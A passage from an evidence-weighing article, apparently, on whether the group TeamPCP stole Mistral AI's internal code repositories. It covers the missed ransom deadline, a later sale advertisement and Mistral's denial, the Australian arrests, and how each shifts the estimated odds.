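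The GitHub case made a bluff by this group less likely, so it might be reasonable to double the ratio for the Mistral offer. The chance that someone took Mistral's internal code would then rise from 94% to 97%.

### After the deadline

TeamPCP's one-week deadline expired around 21 May. A month later, *Mistral AI menacé par une fuite de 450 dépôts privés* (Durand, 2026) still described the files as at risk of release. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed that TeamPCP sold or published them, or that an independent expert examined them.

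A missed deadline is some evidence of a bluff, but a group with real files could also have sold them privately, lost interest or passed them to someone else. If half of the groups with real files would fail to publish by the deadline, and all bluffers would fail to, the chance that someone took internal code falls from 97% back to 94%.

Passing them on is quite plausible. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that TeamPCP gave other criminals, including ShinyHunters, access to its stolen data in return for a share of any ransom. ShinyHunters kept the money, and the two groups fell out publicly. Austin Larsen, a researcher at Google, estimated that TeamPCP had made only tens of thousands of dollars from extortion. If that estimate covers sales too, the group probably didn't get $95,000 for GitHub's code. It might have sold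 Mistral's for $25,000, but that would have been one of its biggest successes.

Some accounts were more definite than the evidence. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that TeamPCP stole 450 repositories containing source code and training data. The seller had offered code for training models, which is different from training data. The entry was also not independent confirmation of the theft, because its claim came from the forum post.

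On 17 September somebody posted a new advertisement, "Selling mistral.ai Source Code". *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported the next day that Mistral denied any intrusion. The denial didn't retract the company's admission in May. TechRadar's Amir pointed out that the code on sale closely resembled the May material.

That resemblance makes a second break-in less likely, but how much we can learn from it about the first depends on what matched. File names from the May offer were public, so anyone could have copied them into a new advertisement. If the contents matched files TeamPCP had privately shown somebody in May, the new seller almost certainly had the same material. To show a second theft, he would have needed something Mistral wrote after May.

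### Who could settle it

Mistral could answer most of the remaining questions by publishing how many repositories the hackers copied and what it means by "core". Google and the police may also know more than they have made public. Mon Guide Finance reports that an analyst from Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, had been inside TeamPCP since March and could see the server where the group kept stolen credentials. Google sent several hundred warnings to victims, but the article doesn't report whether Mistral received one.

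Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August and charged them over their alleged roles as leading members of TeamPCP. Police say the group compromised more than 1,000 organisations. Mon Guide Finance lists Mistral among the targets, but that could refer only to the poisoned packages, so it doesn't confirm that the repositories were stolen.

One of the suspects allegedly used the same email address on a hacking forum and for online storage that held backups of stolen data. Google passed this information to the FBI. If the case goes to trial, a list of what was in those backups could show whether TeamPCP ever had Mistral's code.
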